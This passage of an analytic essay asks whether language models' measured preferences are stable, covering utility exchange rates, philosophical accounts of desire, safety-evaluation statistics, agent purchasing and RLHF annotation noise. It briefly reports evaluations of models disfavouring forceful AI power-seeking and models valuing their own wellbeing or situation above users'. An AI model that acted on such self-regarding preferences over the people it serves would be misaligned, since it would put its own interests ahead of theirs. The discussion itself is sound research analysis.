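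How widely a measured ratio of ten to one applies depends on what it belongs to. If it belongs to the network, it should stay the same whatever character the network plays. It probably wouldn't, since a Llama model's utilities changed completely depending on which politician it was playing. If the ratio belongs to the Assistant, it should be the same in every conversation with the Assistant but may change in other roles. If it belongs to a conversation, two users of the same chatbot could find different ratios.

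GPT-4o's utilities hardly changed after long, unrelated software work, which suggests that they belong to the Assistant. A long discussion of the topic itself would be a stronger test. One commenter asked how 10,000 tokens of conversation with a thoughtful user would affect the answers, and pointed out that some models quickly adopt their user's opinions. Mazeika agreed that models may adjust their values during a conversation.

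### What it takes to have a desire

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, by Goldstein and Levinstein, compares two philosophical accounts of beliefs and desires. Under interpretationism, a system has desires if its behaviour is complex enough and desires explain that behaviour best. Under representationalism, the system must also have internal states that represent the world and help cause its behaviour in the right way.

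Some interpretationists are realists about desires because they think good explanations pick out what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls "real patterns". A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a complete list. Eleven countries form 55 pairs, so if one number for each country predicts GPT-4o's choice in every pair, the eleven numbers describe a real pattern in its answers. But that pattern may exist only in forced choices, whereas a desire to save Japanese lives should also explain actions that would save them.

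Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have desires. If a small change to the prompt makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal in different ways. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) uses the term "robustness strategy" for arguments like this, which hold that behaviour doesn't show a mind if it fails to generalize as a mind's behaviour would.

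Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each conversation may involve a different agent, one wanting to win at chess and another wanting to write a poem. Or a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the different answers. GPT-4o could have desires under either reply, but neither supports the claim about lives. Exchange rates could differ between conversations if each involves a different agent, and if GPT-4o's goal is to please people, it may not care about nationality at all.

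Representationalists can look for evidence inside the model. Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes their question easier to settle, because researchers can examine everything that happens in a language model. Only OpenAI can do this for GPT-4o. Gilg and colleagues' steering of Gemma is the right kind of evidence, but a state that guides choices under only some prompts may not count as a desire.

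Researchers also disagree about whether the character lasts long enough to want anything. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the character is an illusion, since one reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from one in Virginia, with only the text of the conversation to connect them. Keeling and Street (2026) reply in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, where each predicts what the other will do. On this view, the character can persist even if several models take turns producing its replies.

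Keeling and Street compare this exchange to a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. They conclude that the queen and the bard have no minds. Attributing minds to the characters would let us predict much of the game, but the two players' minds explain it more simply. They think chatbots are different because no simpler account predicts the conversation as well. They present this as a plausible position for interpretationists, without arguing that interpretationism is true. If "the model is trying to please the user" predicted the conversation equally well, the same reasoning would imply that the Assistant has no mind.

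### What a safety evaluation assures

Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models increasingly disfavoured outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, although some capable models were exceptions. How much this should reassure a developer depends on whether models would make similar choices outside the questionnaire.

Suppose an evaluator asks 300 independent questions in one format and gets no worrying answers. She can be 95% confident that the model gives worrying answers in that format less than about 1% of the time. If the model has a fixed utility function and the format adds little bias, she can expect a similar rate outside that format.

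On the constructive view, she also has to consider how many formats she tested. Suppose she tries five, chosen at random from the ways people will use the model, and finds no problem in any of them. At 95% confidence, problems could still appear in up to 45% of formats, because if 45% had problems, five random formats would all be clean about 5% of the time (0.55 to the fifth power). She would need about 60 clean formats to lower this limit to 5%, and asking more questions in the same five wouldn't lower it.

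She learns more from a worrying result under one format than from a reassuring one, since the worrying result proves that the model can behave that way. Mazeika made a similar point in defence of the exchange rates, arguing that if someone says they hate people from a certain country, most of us would worry without waiting for proof that they would hurt anyone. This is a good reason to investigate, but people usually volunteer such statements, while GPT-4o had to choose one of two groups.

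*Randomness, Not Representation* uses its experiment with the neutral option to show how an evaluator could pick a format to get a desired result. It also had models rate the same cover letters while playing a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. The models' apparent cultural preferences changed with the role, especially on whether to value the long term over the short term. The study takes GPT-4o's neutral answers as a sign that the model values lives equally, but those answers also come from a single format, so the study's own reasoning applies to them too. A hospital that wants to use GPT-4o to prioritize patients should test it on that task, with the patients' nationalities swapped.

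### Whether a constructed preference deserves weight

Goldstein and Levinstein note that desires matter morally because, on one view of wellbeing, frustrating someone's desires harms them. They add that a being may also need consciousness to be harmed. Even if a model meets these requirements, people still have to decide how to treat a preference it forms only when asked.

We respect people's preferences even when they form them only after being asked. A patient with knee pain may have no preference about surgery until her surgeon asks, but the surgeon still follows her decision if she understood the options and nobody manipulated her. If she changed her mind whenever the surgeon rephrased the question, a careful surgeon would explain the operation again before doing anything irreversible. The same approach seems reasonable for models. A preference that stays the same across several fair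 ways of asking deserves more weight than one that depends on a single phrase.

Before giving a preference weight, we also need to know what it is about. Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The critic who re-ran the code tried part of this experiment on GPT-4o-mini and varied who would receive extra years of healthy life. The model valued these years much more for "you" than for "You (an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture)", and least for "an AI assistant based on the GPT-4 architecture". If the model were expressing concern for itself, adding the description shouldn't have made much difference. It may have answered as if "you" were a human.

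How to read a reported preference also depends on whose preference it is. When the question came from Anthropic's welfare team, Claude Mythos Preview chose a change to its own situation over saving a user several hours 83% of the time. If all the answers come from one subject, 83% is a fairly clear preference, and Anthropic could act on it with one policy for all conversations. If each conversation has its own subject, 83% is more like the result of a vote. A single policy would then give 17% of the subjects something they didn't choose, so it would be better to ask in each conversation where that is practical.

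### Whether to measure an agent's default or replace it

People who delegate a purchase to an AI agent mostly want it to follow their preferences rather than its own. Reusens and colleagues point out that companies already offer personalized travel agents based on language models. In their hotel experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro valued access to the hotel club at HK$849, whereas guests had valued it at HK$437. If the club cost HK$600, Gemini would buy it for an average guest, who would be HK$163 better off without it.

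On the fixed-utility view, a developer could measure Gemini's default valuation of the club and correct it by multiplying by 437/849, or about 0.51. But the models' valuations fell by about half when the prompt described the club in less detail. Gemini might value a hotel with a short description at HK$425, and the correction would reduce that to about HK$219, half of what the guest would pay. Reusens and colleagues also mention earlier evidence that fine-tuning can bring models' willingness to pay closer to people's, but a developer would have to check that the improvement holds for different descriptions.

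The constructive view suggests specifying the preference for the task. For example, the user could tell the agent to pay up to HK$400 for club access, then easily check whether it kept to that limit. Goldstein and Levinstein see the fact that AI agents get their goals from the user's prompt as a reason against attributing desires to them, but when we delegate a task, we want the agent's goals to come from the prompt.

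Users can't specify every preference. A user who mentions the club may forget to say how much a quiet room is worth, and the agent will then use its default. It therefore makes sense to specify the preferences that matter most and use real listings to measure the agent's defaults for the rest. The agent could also ask the user, but its question may influence the answer, as the landlord's analyst could influence the tenant's, so users should be wary of an agent that earns a commission from the hotel.

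### Constructed preferences in the training labels

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called annotators compare or rate a model's answers. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In the usual version, the scores r of two answers predict how often annotators choose A over B:

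$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

The reward model is thus a fixed utility function by design, whether or not the annotators had one.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators' answers didn't express genuine preferences. They distinguish genuine preferences from constructed ones, from errors caused by the task, and from "non-attitudes", which are answers from people who have no opinion. The idea of non-attitudes comes from a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often almost unrelated.

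Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these in training data by searching a dataset called PRISM for exchanges that the same annotator had rated more than once. They found 44 cases in which the ratings of an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One annotator rated a "Hello" and the model's greeting in return at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced one time and evasive the next.

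Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These proportions don't apply to annotations in general, because every case was already inconsistent. The classification also relied on judging whether the content gave people anything to have a preference about.

In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful requests were. On three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rephrased version. Carelessness could explain this, though Ghafouri and colleagues say inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks.

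What a reward model learns from such labels depends on how people answer when they have no preference. If 40% of annotators have no preference between answers A and B, and 90% of the rest choose A, the total share of labels favoring A depends on how that 40% answer.

| Annotators without a preference | Share choosing A | Reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2.20 |
| 40%, who choose at random | 74% | 1.05 |
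| 40%, who choose the longer answer, which is A | 94% | 2.75 |
| 40%, who choose the longer answer, which is B | 54% | 0.16 |

If annotators without a preference choose at random, the gap between the scores shrinks, but the same answer still scores higher. But if they choose the longer answer, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. If they made up half of the annotators and B were longer, only 45% of all annotators would choose A, and the reward model would wrongly score B higher.

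Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated requests as more harmful, by 13 points on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests. The scale itself may explain part of this, because if someone rates everything above 95, their ratings can't differ by more than 5 points. Removing inconsistent annotators could then favour strict annotators instead of those with genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model.

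They recommend excluding non-attitudes or giving them less weight, but treating constructed preferences differently. They think it can be reasonable to treat A as a weak preference in training if an annotator chooses it in 75% of contexts because different legitimate considerations come to mind. It isn't reasonable if the choice depends on surface wording or the order of the answers.

Following Gregory and colleagues' approach to environmental values, developers could go further and help annotators construct their preferences well. For the question about Kanye, they could ask annotators separately whether the answer is balanced and whether it is evasive, then ask which matters more. Each label would take longer, so developers might reserve this method for contested topics. But it would record why the annotator preferred one answer, which a single rating of 87 or 54 doesn't.
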